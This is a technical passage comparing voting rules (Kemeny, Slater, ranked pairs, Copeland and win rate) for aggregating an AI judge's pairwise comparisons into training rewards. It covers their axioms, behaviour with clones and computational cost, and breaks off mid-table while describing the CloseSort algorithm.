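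Win rate gives the ranking A, C, D, B. B falls from a tie for first under Copeland to last because its two wins were narrow and it lost all 11 calls against A. According to Tideman, Borda justified his score by arguing that each candidate a voter places below x should add equally to our estimate of x's merit. On that view, 11 calls against one opponent are as informative as 11 calls spread over several.

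The win-rate order, A, C, D, B, reverses four of the six arrows, whose margins total 20. Each response except B lost to the one ranked directly below it. The order contradicts 35 of the 66 calls, while the opposite order, B, D, C, A, would contradict only 31.

This happens because win rate fits numbers to the judgments and then orders the responses by those numbers. If we choose one value r per response to minimize the squared error between the differences r(x) − r(y) and the margins m(x, y), the best values are the win-rate sums divided by the number of responses. In the example they are 1.75 for A, 0.25 for C, −0.25 for D and −1.75 for B. The wide gap between A and B is in the right direction, and the pairs that win rate gets wrong are closer together. But the fit is poor, since these values account for only about 9% of the total squared margin. The rest is cyclic, and no set of scores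 could capture it. The example is an extreme case, chosen so that the rules give different rankings.

Kemeny and win rate can diverge only to a limited extent. According to *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), Kemeny's first response always has a higher Borda score than its last, and Kemeny always ranks Borda's first response above Borda's last. Here, Kemeny's order is C, A, B, D, and C has a higher sum than D. Borda ranks A first and B last, and Kemeny also places A above B. The guarantee covers only the first and last responses in each ranking, so it doesn't constrain the order of those between them.

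The same 66 calls have now produced five different results:

| Rule | Result | Arrows reversed | Total margin reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slater | A, B, D, C | 1 | 9 |
| Kemeny | C, A, B, D | 2 | 8 |
| Ranked pairs | D, C, A, B | 3 | 9 |
| Win rate | A, C, D, B | 4 | 20 |
| Copeland | A and B tied, then C and D tied | Depends on how ties are broken | Depends on how ties are broken |

### Direction, order and size of the margins

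Slater and Copeland use only the direction of each arrow. If we replaced the 11–0 verdict with 6–5, neither result would change. Ranked pairs also uses the order of the margins, from widest to narrowest, but not how much they differ. Kemeny and win rate use the size of each margin.

A single formula connects the three rules that search for a ranking. It raises every margin to the power p and selects the ranking whose reversed arrows have the smallest total. With p = 0, every arrow counts as 1, which gives Slater's rule, and p = 1 gives Kemeny's. If no two margins are equal, a large enough p makes the largest reversed margin outweigh all the smaller ones combined, which gives the same ranking as ranked pairs. In the example, p = 2 is large enough.

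| Power | Total for A, B, D, C | Total for C, A, B, D | Total for D, C, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | **8** | 9 |
| 2 | 81 | 50 | **35** |

The choice among the three rules therefore depends on how much more a clear verdict should count than a narrow one. Under Kemeny, a margin of 9 counts nine times as much as a margin of 1. That is natural if each call is a vote, but less obviously right if the margin measures how far to trust the verdict.

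In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan instead weight each arrow by the logarithm of the odds that one item beats the other, so near-unanimous verdicts count for more. They add half a call to each side to avoid dividing by zero. The totals for the three rankings above then become 1.95, 1.50 and 1.57, and the order C, A, B, D again wins narrowly.

They also give an example with the same six arrows as here but different weights. Slater still returns A, B, D, C because it uses only the directions of the arrows, and the weighted optimum is again C, A, B, D. But when we run ranked pairs on their weights, it also returns C, A, B, D, because A→D is now stronger than D→C. So whether ranked pairs and Kemeny disagree depends on the margins and can't be determined from the majority graph alone.

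Liu, Chen and Yan generated 2,000 random sets of weights for each group size to measure how often direction and size lead to different rankings. The Slater order was not the weighted optimum in 14.7% of cases with four items, 28.6% with eight and 63.6% with 32. These figures probably overstate the difference for AI feedback, because the two rules can differ only when there is a cycle, and the weights came from random points in a plane, a method that produces a cycle in almost every set of 14 items.

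An even number of calls can leave a pair tied, with a margin of zero and no arrow. Kemeny and win rate need no adjustment because the pair adds nothing. Copeland counts it as neither a win nor a loss. How Slater's rule handles ties is less settled. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) notes that some definitions of the rule cover only tournaments, which have no ties. Ranked pairs may go through every arrow without producing a complete ranking, and a developer then needs another way to order the responses that remain unconnected.

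### One judge call per pair

If the judge compares each pair only once, every margin is 1 and most of these distinctions disappear. Suppose the single calls have the same six winners as before.

Kemeny is equivalent to Slater here, because adding up margins of 1 is the same as counting arrows. Both return A, B, D, C. The two rules are equivalent whenever all margins are the same size, which also happens when a judge gives the same verdict every time a comparison is repeated.

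Win rate becomes the same rule as Copeland, because the sum of a response's margins is now its wins minus its losses. A and B tie with two wins each, and C and D tie with one each. B no longer ranks last, because the rule no longer uses the margin sizes that put it there.

When all margins are equal, ranked pairs has no basis for sorting the arrows, and Tideman notes that it may take them in any order. In his example, two near-identical candidates, y and z, can end up at opposite ends of the ranking, with z first even though y beat z. More generally, with equal margins, ranked pairs can return any ranking in which each response beat the one directly below it. Locking those neighbouring arrows first produces such a ranking, because every arrow that contradicts it would then close a cycle.

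In the four-response example, these are the five rankings in the table of ways to break the cycles. Each response comes first in at least one ranking and last in at least one other. If a program shuffles the six arrows at random, the probabilities are as follows.

| Ranking | Share of the 720 possible shuffles |
|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | 48% |
| C, A, B, D | 16% |
| B, D, C, A | 16% |
| B, C, A, D | 13% |
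| D, C, A, B | 6% |

With 11 calls per pair, ranked pairs returned D, C, A, B, but that order is now the least likely. A program that doesn't shuffle the pairs orders them by a hidden rule. If it goes through them alphabetically, it locks A→B, C→A, A→D and B→D, and returns C, A, B, D every time. The labels usually reflect the order in which the model generated the responses, so the rewards would depend partly on that order.

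Voting theorists have ways to handle such ties, but these don't transfer easily to AI feedback. Bachmeier and colleagues use a version of ranked pairs that returns every ranking some tie-breaking order could produce, which here means all five. Tideman suggests picking a voter at random and choosing whichever tied winner that voter ranks highest. *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) adds a specific tie-breaking rule to the procedure. An AI judge that only compares pairs has no complete ranking to consult, but a developer could get one with a single extra call that shows the judge the whole group.

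Schulze's rule and Split Cycle avoid arbitrary choices but lose more information. Every arrow in the example belongs to a cycle, and because all the margins are equal, each arrow ties for the narrowest in its cycle, so Split Cycle discards all six. Under Schulze's rule, each response can reach every other by a path of strength 1. Both rules therefore declare a four-way tie, and the group provides no training signal.

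A few more calls only partly solve the problem for ranked pairs. With three calls per pair, every margin is 1 or 3, so many of the 28 pairs in a group of eight have the same margin. With an odd number of calls per pair, all 28 margins can differ only if that number is at least 55. Tied margins matter only when they affect which arrow in a cycle the procedure skips, but this will happen often when there are cycles, because only a small number of calls is practical in training.

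The collapse also applies to the training method in *Voting with the Graph*. Liu and colleagues have only one verdict per pair, and they look for a ranking that keeps as many arrows as possible. They describe the result as an approximation to the Kemeny ranking, which is accurate when there are no ties, but with equal margins it is just as much an approximation to Slater's. Their win-rate baseline is Copeland under the same conditions, if a tie counts as half a win. Their experiment therefore compares two ways of using arrow directions, and we can't learn from it whether the size of the margins is useful.

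Their method approximates the Slater ranking with a greedy procedure that fills one place at a time. It gives the highest open place to any response that no other remaining response beats, and the lowest open place to any response that beats none of the others. If there is no response of either kind, it gives the highest open place to the remaining response with the most wins minus losses. In the example, A and B tie for first place. If the procedure picks A, it finds the Slater ranking A, B, D, C. If it picks B, the other three form a cycle and tie, so it may produce B, A, D, C. That ranking reverses both A→B and C→A, whereas the Slater ranking reverses only C→A.

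Margins can also come from the judge's probabilities. In constitutional AI, an early form of RLAIF that Conitzer and colleagues describe, developers record the probability that the judge assigns to each of the two possible answers. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1 supplies a margin of 0.8 from one call. Exact ties become rare, and all five rules can again return different results. However, the margins are only as good as the probabilities. If the judge gives its preferred answer the same probability on easy and difficult pairs, the rules would return to something close to the one-call case.

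## Which consistency properties does each rule satisfy?

The five rules turned the same 66 judge calls into five different results, and we can't tell from the calls which is right. Voting theorists instead compare rules by setting out conditions that a reasonable rule should meet, called axioms, and proving which rules meet them. Eight of these axioms have some bearing on rewards.

| Property | Definition | What a failure does to the rewards |
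|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | A response that beats every other by majority comes first | The highest reward goes to a response that lost to the Condorcet winner |
| Agreement with an acyclic majority graph | If a tournament has no cycle, the ranking follows every arrow | Rewards contradict a judge that was perfectly consistent |
| Pareto optimality | If every voter prefers x to y, x ranks above y | Training favours y over x, although nobody preferred y |
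| Monotonicity | A response in first place stays there if it wins more calls | Winning a comparison can cost a response the top reward |
| Reinforcement | If two batches of judgments on the same responses give the same ranking, the combined batch gives it too | Rewards change when a developer adds data that agreed with them |
| Independence of clones | Adding a clone doesn't change the order of the other responses and the best-placed clone | Rewards depend on how many near-copies the model happened to write |
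| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | The order of x and y depends only on comparisons between x and y | A third response can swap the rewards of x and y |
| Local IIA | Removing the first or last response doesn't reorder the rest | Dropping the worst response reorders the better ones |

The rules compare as follows.

| Property | Kemeny | Slater | Ranked pairs | Copeland | Win rate (Borda) |
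|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreement with an acyclic tournament | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pareto optimality, if voters submit rankings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Independence of clones | No | No | Yes, with a suitable tie-break | No | No |
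| IIA | No | No | No | No | No |
| Local IIA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Published comparisons usually leave out Slater's rule. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* points out that it is the special case of Kemeny's rule in which the arrows have no weights. Most of the entries in Slater's column therefore follow from the arguments for Kemeny.

### Condorcet winners

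Win rate is the only one of the five rules that can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. If a Kemeny or Slater ranking put another response first, moving the Condorcet winner to the top would make the ranking agree with more arrows and violate no new ones, so the original ranking could not have been optimal. Ranked pairs keeps every arrow from the winner, because no arrow points to the winner and so none of its arrows can be part of a cycle. Under Copeland, the winner has the highest possible score.

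To see how win rate fails, suppose five voters rank three responses.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A beats both B and C by 3–2, so A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count ranks B first, because it awards two points for a first place and one for a second, which gives B 7 points, A 6 and C 2. These points equal the number of pairwise comparisons each response won, so a judge that made five calls per pair with the same results would produce the same order.

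A, B and C have win rates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.5, so B's advantage in training would be twice A's. B leads only because of C, which lost to B in all five calls but to A in only three. If the model hadn't written C, A would have received the higher reward.

Changing the number of points for each place doesn't help. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, show that no rule that assigns points by place always picks the Condorcet winner. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) covers a rule that does, which repeatedly drops the response with the lowest Borda score and recalculates the scores. A Condorcet winner survives every round because its margins are all positive, which makes its score positive, while all the scores add up to zero, so some other response must score lower. In the example, C drops out first and then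 A beats B. The method needs no extra judge calls.

It can still misplace responses lower in the ranking. If A beats B by 9 and C by 1, and B beats C by 1, then B drops out first and finishes below C. The majority graph has no cycle here, so Kemeny, Slater, ranked pairs and Copeland all return A, B, C.

Copeland is guaranteed to agree with an acyclic graph only if there are no ties. Suppose A beats B and ties with C, D and E, while B beats C, D and E. There is no cycle, but Copeland ranks B above A, with scores of 2 and 1. A judge that may declare ties, as in *Voting with the Graph*, can produce this pattern.

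### Unanimous verdicts and extra wins

All five rules are Pareto optimal when every voter submits a complete ranking, meaning that the rules place x above y whenever every voter prefers x to y. In that case, x does at least as well as y against any third response, so x has the higher win rate and the higher Copeland score. For the same reason, a Kemeny or Slater ranking with y above x would score better if the two swapped places. Ranked pairs locks in the unanimous preferences first, and these can't form a cycle because every voter's ranking agrees with all of them.

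An AI judge that answers each pair separately doesn't fit this assumption. In the four-response example, A beat B in all 11 calls, yet Copeland tied them because they had the same number of majority wins. No rule can guarantee that the winner of every unanimous pair ranks higher, since a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on every call. With one call per pair, every verdict is unanimous, including those in a cycle. Pareto optimality is therefore useful to a developer who pools rankings from several people or models, but it guarantees little when there is a single judge.

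Monotonicity, as defined above, protects only first place. Under Copeland and win rate, a response can never drop a place by winning, because an extra win raises its score and lowers only its opponent's. Ranked pairs lacks this stronger guarantee. For example, suppose the widest margins among six responses are, in descending order, V→Y, Z→X, Z→U, Z→W, V→X, Y→Z, X→Y, U→V and W→V, and X also narrowly beat U and W. Ranked pairs skips X→Y, U→V and W→V, and X comes fourth, behind V, Y and Z. If X then wins a few more calls against Y, so that X→Y moves ahead of Y→Z, ranked pairs locks X→Y and skips Y→Z, so it also locks U→V and W→V. X falls to fifth, behind Z, U, W and V. Voting theorists can mostly ignore such cases because an election has one winner, but in training every place affects a reward.

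### Clones when one model writes every response

Near-copies are likely in a training group, and they should become more common as training makes the favoured responses more probable. The number of copies depends on how often the model writes a response, so if a rule is sensitive to clones, the reward depends on that frequency as well as on the response's quality.

The five-voter example contains clones. In Tideman's definition, as Berker and colleagues state it, a set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks another candidate between them. B and C meet this condition, although every voter ranks C below B. Without C, A beats B by 3–2 and wins. So under win rate, a model that writes both B and a sloppier version of B raises B's score.

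Kemeny can fail in the opposite direction, with copies hurting the response they resemble. Suppose A beats B by 5, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. Kemeny returns A, B, C, which contradicts only C's narrow win over A. If the model writes more copies of A, C beats each of them by 1, so ranking the copies first contradicts a larger total margin.

| Copies of A in the group | Cost of putting the copies of A first | Cost of putting C first |
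|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

With four copies of A, the ranking with the least total disagreement reverses B's win over C instead, so it puts C first, then the copies of A, then B. In a training run, A could lose the top reward just because earlier updates had made it common. Ranked pairs still puts a copy of A first, however many there are, because it locks in the copies' wins over B, then B's win over C, and skips C's wins over the copies.

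Copeland and Slater fail in an even simpler case. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, so Copeland ties the three. One clone of A that loses to A is then added.

| Response | Beats | Loses to | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, clone | C | +1 |
| C | A, clone | B | +1 |
| B | C | A, clone | −1 |
| Clone of A | B | A, C | −1 |

A and C move above B, although no verdict among the original three has changed. C benefits because it beats both A and A's clone. Under Slater, A, B or C could come first before the clone was added. Afterwards, only C can, because reversing B→C is the only single reversal that breaks both cycles.

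Ranked pairs keeps its advantage on clones only if the margins differ. With one judge call per pair, the margins are all equal. If the rule then considers the pairwise results in random order, A, B and C come first equally often before A's clone is added. Afterwards, C comes first in 48% of shuffles, A or its clone in 36%, and B in 16%. Zavist and Tideman found that the original version of the rule, which accepts every result that some tie-breaking order could produce, isn't fully independent of clones. Their remedy breaks ties with one fixed voter's ranking.

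Independence of clones also has a gap that matters more for rewards than for elections. For rankings, the definition tracks only the best-placed clone, so the others could land anywhere below it, and two nearly identical responses could get very different rewards. Berker and colleagues study a stronger property, composition consistency, which keeps clones next to each other and orders them as if the rule had ranked them alone. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) reports that Slater, Copeland and all rules that award points by position fail it. Ranked pairs with the fixed-voter tie-break satisfies it. Berker and colleagues prove that no ranking rule can satisfy it while treating all voters equally, but observe that this problem doesn't arise when the number of voters is odd.

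Few real responses are exact clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) tests voting rules on data that include Scottish elections and figure skating. Ranked pairs was much more robust than Borda, especially for near-clones. In the Scottish data, ranked pairs satisfied the property for 94% of near-clone pairs, compared with 78% of all pairs. In training, the model produces clones without anyone intending it, though someone could also add them on purpose.

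### Clone-robust reward learning

Clones cause similar trouble when developers fit a reward model offline. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one barely changes the rewards. More exactly, for every tolerance δ there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ, and the two near-copies get rewards within δ of each other. For text, distance could be measured between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about.

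The standard method fits Bradley–Terry rewards by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large rewards. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method isn't robust to copies of a response. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, it ranks responses by their average win rates. Like Borda, it therefore counts each copy of a response again in every other response's average.

Their solution gives each response y a weight w(y), equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. The weighted fit then orders responses by a weighted win rate,

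W(x) = the sum of w(y) · p(x beats y) over all responses y,

where p(x beats y) is the share of comparisons that x wins against y. In one illustration, three responses are at corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its copy share the remaining 0.42. Together they count for only slightly more than the original did alone. The proof of robustness assumes that people's preferences change gradually as the content changes.

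Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test with one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but adding clones to the data moved art to the top. The averages hardly changed with the weighted method. The researchers designed the synthetic data to show the problem, and they say the test doesn't measure how common clones are in practice.

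A developer could apply the same weights to win rates within a training group without extra judge calls. The weights would help with near-duplicates, but not with a case like C in the five-voter example, because a response that everyone finds clearly worse than B shouldn't be close to B in content. They would also be wrong for self-play preference optimisation, where each response competes with the model's current output and the most frequent responses should count most.

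### Arrow's theorem

No rule in the table satisfies IIA, and a better rule wouldn't fix this. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, a rule that turns every possible set of voters' rankings into one ranking can't satisfy both Pareto optimality and IIA unless it is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's strict preferences always prevail.

When a judge's verdicts form a cycle, a shorter argument than Arrow's shows that no rule can both follow the majority in groups of two responses and satisfy IIA. IIA would require the rule to follow the majority on every pair in a larger group too, which no ranking can do if there is a cycle. Arrow's theorem is more general because it also covers rules that ignore majorities, and it holds even if every voter is consistent.

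In training, the theorem means that a response's reward depends on which other responses the model wrote. Kemeny ranked the four-response example C, A, B, D. If the model hadn't written A, the remaining arrows would be B→D, B→C and D→C, which form no cycle, and the ranking would be B, D, C. C would drop from first to last even though its verdicts against B and D hadn't changed. Some of this variation should average out over many groups, but each update would still use the rewards from a particular group.

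Scoring each response separately would avoid the problem, because Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. GRPO would still subtract the group mean, so a response's advantage would depend on the rest of the group, but the order of two responses would not.

Some rules meet a weaker condition, local IIA, which requires that removing the first or last response leave the others in the same order. Kemeny and Slater meet it, unless there are ties, because any run of neighbouring responses in their rankings must already be in an optimal order, since reordering the run affects only the pairs inside it. Ranked pairs also meets it, because a response in last place has no locked arrow leading away from it and so can't help to close a cycle. A similar argument applies to first place.

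Win rate doesn't satisfy this property. In the four-response example, it ranked the responses A, C, D, B. If we remove B, which was last, A's margins sum to −4 while C's and D's each sum to 2, so A drops from first to last. A developer who filters out a truncated or broken response before calculating win rates could change which response gets the highest reward.

Whether IIA is desirable is debatable. Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that it is too strict because it prevents a rule from accounting for how strongly people prefer one option to another. He relaxes it just enough to allow this and finds that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies both the relaxed version and several conditions that nearly all voting rules meet. This is a serious argument for win rate, since comparisons with other responses can show how far apart two responses are.

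### Reinforcement and the case for Kemeny

Young and Levenglick (1978) proved that Kemeny's is the only ranking rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement and a Condorcet condition. A neutral rule treats all responses alike, so breaking ties alphabetically isn't neutral. Their Condorcet condition is stronger than the one in the table. A rule must never place a response directly below one that it beat, and if two neighbours in the ranking are tied, swapping them must give an equally good ranking.

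Kemeny satisfies reinforcement because the number of calls that a ranking contradicts adds up across batches. If one ranking has the lowest total in both batches, it has the lowest total overall. Borda scores add up in the same way, so Borda satisfies reinforcement too. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) uses Borda as its example of a rule that has this property and treats voters and candidates equally but isn't independent of clones. Ranked pairs is neutral and meets the Condorcet condition, so by the theorem it must fail reinforcement.

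A small example shows that Slater and Copeland fail reinforcement. In the first batch, A beats B by 5, B beats C by 1, and C beats A by 1. In the second, B beats C, C beats A, and B beats A, each by 1. Slater returns three tied rankings for the first batch, including B, C, A, and only B, C, A for the second. Reinforcement therefore requires B, C, A to be the only ranking for the combined data. But in the combined data A beats B by 4, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 2, so Slater returns the same three rankings as in the first batch. Copeland ranks B, C, A in the second batch but ties all three in both the first batch and the combined data.

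Kemeny's guarantee applies only when the batches agree on a whole ranking. If they agree only on the best response, combining them can change the winner.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins by 3 | B wins by 5 | B wins by 2 |
| B against C | B wins by 9 | C wins by 7 | B wins by 2 |
| A against C | C wins by 1 | A wins by 7 | A wins by 6 |
| Kemeny ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, A, C |

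Young and Levenglick show that this can't be avoided: no rule that always picks the Condorcet winner satisfies reinforcement for winners.

Reinforcement hardly matters in online training, because two groups have no responses in common. It matters when a developer adds more calls on the same group, pools two judges, or merges stored datasets that cover the same responses. Young and Levenglick's theorem is therefore a much better argument for using Kemeny in offline cleaning than in online training.

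### Do election properties matter for noisy judgments?

Axioms are most persuasive when the judgments come from people who disagree. A developer then can't use accuracy to choose between the rules, and has to justify overruling some of the people. A property such as Condorcet consistency provides a reason that doesn't depend on who was overruled. A rule that satisfies an axiom also does so for every possible set of verdicts, which is reassuring in a training loop that ranks thousands of groups without anyone checking them.

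If the judgments are noisy measurements of quality, a rule should return the order most likely to be right, even though this order can violate the axioms. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* derives such a rule for voters who compare some pairs more reliably than others. The rule is Pareto optimal and treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, but it satisfies neither Condorcet consistency nor local IIA.

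The five-voter example shows why. Suppose the votes are five independent calls per pair, and the judge is right 60% of the time about neighbours in the true order and 90% of the time about the best and worst responses. A beat B and C by 3–2 each, and B beat C by 5–0. If the true order were A, B, C, the judge should have been 90% accurate on A against C, but it split 3–2. If the true order were B, A, C, the 90% pair would be B against C, where the judge was unanimous. The observed calls are 24 times as probable under B, A, C as under A, B, C. Win rate returns B, A, C, which is the right answer here, though it would count as a failure in an election. If the judge were equally reliable on every pair, A, B, C would be the most probable order.

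IIA also looks less attractive from this point of view, because a comparison with a third response is indirect evidence about the first two. Even independence of clones is open to question. When four copies of A each lost to C by 1, Kemeny moved C to the top. If the copies are really the same answer, the judge has compared that answer with C four times as often, and C leads it by 4 calls in total, while B leads C by only 3. If the judge makes independent errors at the same rate on every call, B's win over C is now the verdict most likely to be wrong, so Kemeny's reversal of it is correct.

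Young (1994) argues in *Optimal Group Decisions* that, under suitable conditions, viewing votes as differing values and viewing them as errors about a true order lead to the same method, which a slightly weaker form of IIA characterises. For AI feedback, independence of errors is the most doubtful of these conditions. A judge with a consistent bias would probably make the same mistake on all four copies of A, and Kemeny would count it four times.

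## What does each rule cost in computation and judge calls?

Copeland and win rate need one sum per response and a sort, which takes almost no time. For Kemeny and Slater, every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of responses. But the groups of responses in online training are so small that even these two rules take almost no time, and the judge accounts for most of the computation.

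### What the hardness results mean

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. This means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one in decades. An algorithm is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Peters (2026) explains in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* that finding a Kemeny ranking is the same problem as removing all cycles from a graph by reversing arrows whose total weight is as small as possible. That problem was already known to be NP-hard, and voters' rankings can produce any such graph.

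The 1989 argument relies on graphs in which some pairs are tied. The problem stays hard even when every pair has a winner, as in Slater's rule on a tournament, but this was an open question from 1992 until Alon proved it in 2006. Conitzer found a more direct proof the same year, and Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo published another in 2007. This result matters more for AI feedback than the 1989 one, because a single judge that answers each pair separately can produce any tournament, including the hard cases, with one call per pair.

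Voters who submit complete rankings can't produce every tournament so easily, so theorists asked how few voters are enough to make Kemeny aggregation hard. With two voters it is easy, because either voter's ranking is optimal. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that it is hard with four. The case of three stayed open until July 2026, when Peters proved that it is hard too, using a construction that the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found in about four hours. Peters also verified the result in the proof-checking language Lean. Péter Madarasi proved the same result independently in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*.

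Peters starts from the known hard problem of splitting the points of a graph into two sides so that as many edges as possible cross between them. Six blocks of candidates represent each point. The majority preferences among these blocks form cycles, and exactly two orders break the cycles while reversing the fewest majorities. Each order stands for one side of the split. Each edge adds two more candidates, and the best ranking reverses fewer majorities if that edge crosses. A program that always found the Kemeny ranking would therefore also find the best split. Every majority in the construction is 2 to 1, so all margins are equal and the proof covers Slater's rule too.

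Madarasi shows that even checking whether a given ranking is optimal is hard. He also identifies an easy case, in which more than two thirds of the voters agree on every pair and the majorities therefore can't form a cycle. This guarantee doesn't hold for a judge that compares pairs. In the example with 66 calls, A beat D 8–3, D beat C 9–2 and C beat A 10–1, which is a cycle even though every majority exceeds two thirds.

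Ranked pairs is fast if the program has a fixed way to break ties. It sorts the arrows and goes through them once, which takes 28 steps for eight responses. Finding every response that could come first under some tie-break is harder. Brill and Fischer showed in 2012 that this problem is NP-complete, and Wang, Sikdar and colleagues developed search methods for it in *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2019). The problem is easy with one call per pair and no ties, because a response can then come first exactly when a path of arrows leads from it to every other response. It can be hard only when some margins are equal and others differ.

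River, a newer relative of ranked pairs and the subject of *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (2025), avoids the problem. It also takes the arrows from the largest margin to the smallest, but it keeps at most one arrow into each response. The arrows it keeps form a tree with the winner at the root, and an algorithm can find all possible winners in polynomial time. That is useful for an election, but the tree doesn't determine how to order responses on different branches, so a developer would need another rule to compute rewards for training.

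### Exact rankings for small groups

NP-hardness describes how the cost grows, and eight responses are too few for the growth to matter. A program could test all 40,320 rankings, but dynamic programming over subsets is much quicker. It finds the best ranking of every subset of the responses, starting with the smallest. For a subset S, it tries each response x in last place:

cost(S) = the minimum over x in S of [cost(S without x) + the margins by which x beat the others in S].

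The added margins are there because x ranks below responses that it beat. The program doesn't need to know how the others are ordered, only their lowest cost, which it has already stored. In the four-response example, the last step looks like this:

| Response in last place | Best order of the other three | Its cost | Added cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D, C | 0 | 11 + 5 | 16 |
| B | D, C, A | 5 | 3 + 1 | 9 |
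| C | A, B, D | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| D | C, A, B | 1 | 7 | **8** |

The lowest total gives C, A, B, D, the Kemeny ranking. The same program computes Slater if we set every margin to 1.

The number of subsets grows from 256 for eight responses to 262,144 for 18. Liu, Chen and Yan measured running times of 57 microseconds for six items and 0.44 seconds for 18 on a single processor thread. The work is proportional to n·2ⁿ for n responses, which suggests about 0.3 milliseconds for eight and 0.1 seconds for 16. At the same rate, 25 responses would take over a minute, and 30 would take nearly an hour and require storing about a billion subsets.

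Two shortcuts extend this range. If every response in one part of the group beats every response in the rest, the program can rank the two parts separately. It can also fix the order of some pairs in advance. In the example, A beat B by 11, while B beat C and D by only 1 and 3. In any ranking with B above A, moving B to just below A would gain 11 and lose at most 4, so every Kemeny ranking has A above B. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (2025) develops stronger tests of this type that use only whole-number arithmetic, so rounding can't affect the result.

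The hardness results start to matter when a single ranking covers dozens or hundreds of items, such as all the models on a leaderboard. They don't matter for a stored dataset with four or eight responses per prompt, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt has its own small ranking.

### Approximations for large sets

The simplest way to approximate Kemeny is to sort by wins. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, prove that this ranking contradicts at most five times as many calls as the best ranking, provided every pair has the same total weight. They also construct tournaments where the ratio comes arbitrarily close to five. Win rate is thus an approximate Kemeny rule, and with one call per pair Copeland is an approximate Slater rule. In the four-response example, the win-rate order contradicts 35 calls and the Kemeny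 ranking 23, a ratio of about 1.5. A factor of five is a weak guarantee for training, since it allows a ranking to reverse ten of 28 arrows when the best ranking reverses only two.

Randomised pivoting works like the sorting algorithm quicksort. The program picks a response at random, puts those that beat it above and the others below, and repeats this within each part. In the four-response example with one call per pair, picking B or D first gives A, B, D, C, which reverses one arrow, while picking A or C first reverses two. The average is 1.5 reversals. A program can run the method several times and keep the best result. Ailon, Charikar and Newman proved that on any tournament the expected number of reversals is at most three times the minimum.

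*Voting with the Graph* uses a greedy method from Eades, Lin and Smyth that fills the ranking from both ends. The method takes time roughly proportional to the number of arrows and returns the correct order whenever a tournament has no cycle.

Much closer approximations are possible in theory. In *How to Rank with Few Errors*, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy give a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which means that for any tolerance, such as 1%, there is a polynomial-time algorithm that gets within that tolerance of the minimum number of reversals. The running time has to rise steeply as the tolerance shrinks, because the number of reversals is a whole number, so a close enough approximation is exact. For a group of eight, the exact method is simpler and faster.

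Developers who pool complete rankings can minimise the total difference in positions, known as Spearman's footrule, instead of the number of pairs in disagreement. According to *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026), the resulting ranking has at most twice as many pairwise disagreements as the Kemeny optimum.

Some restricted classes of tournament also have exact polynomial-time algorithms, though these aren't always practical. *Tournament Ranking* (2026) presents one whose running time grows as n⁹. Ignoring constant factors, it takes more steps than dynamic programming for groups of up to about 43 items.

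### CloseSort: an exact method for rank-two log-odds

CloseSort, the algorithm in *Close and Sort*, is much faster, but it needs the judgments to have a particular structure. Let W(i, j) be the logarithm of the odds that i beats j. The matrix of these values has rank two if each response i has a pair of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) such that

W(i, j) = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

If every y is 1, this becomes xᵢ − xⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model with x as the reward. Other values of y allow cycles.

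The algorithm treats each pair of numbers as an arrow in the plane. It adds a closing vector, equal to minus the sum of the others, sorts all the vectors by direction, and reads off the ranking anticlockwise from the closing vector. In the four-item example from *Close and Sort* mentioned earlier, the vectors are:

| Item | Vector | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 3) | 72° |
| D | (0, 2) | 90° |
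| Closing vector | (−2, 2) | 135° |
| C | (−3, −4) | 233° |
| A | (4, −3) | 323° |

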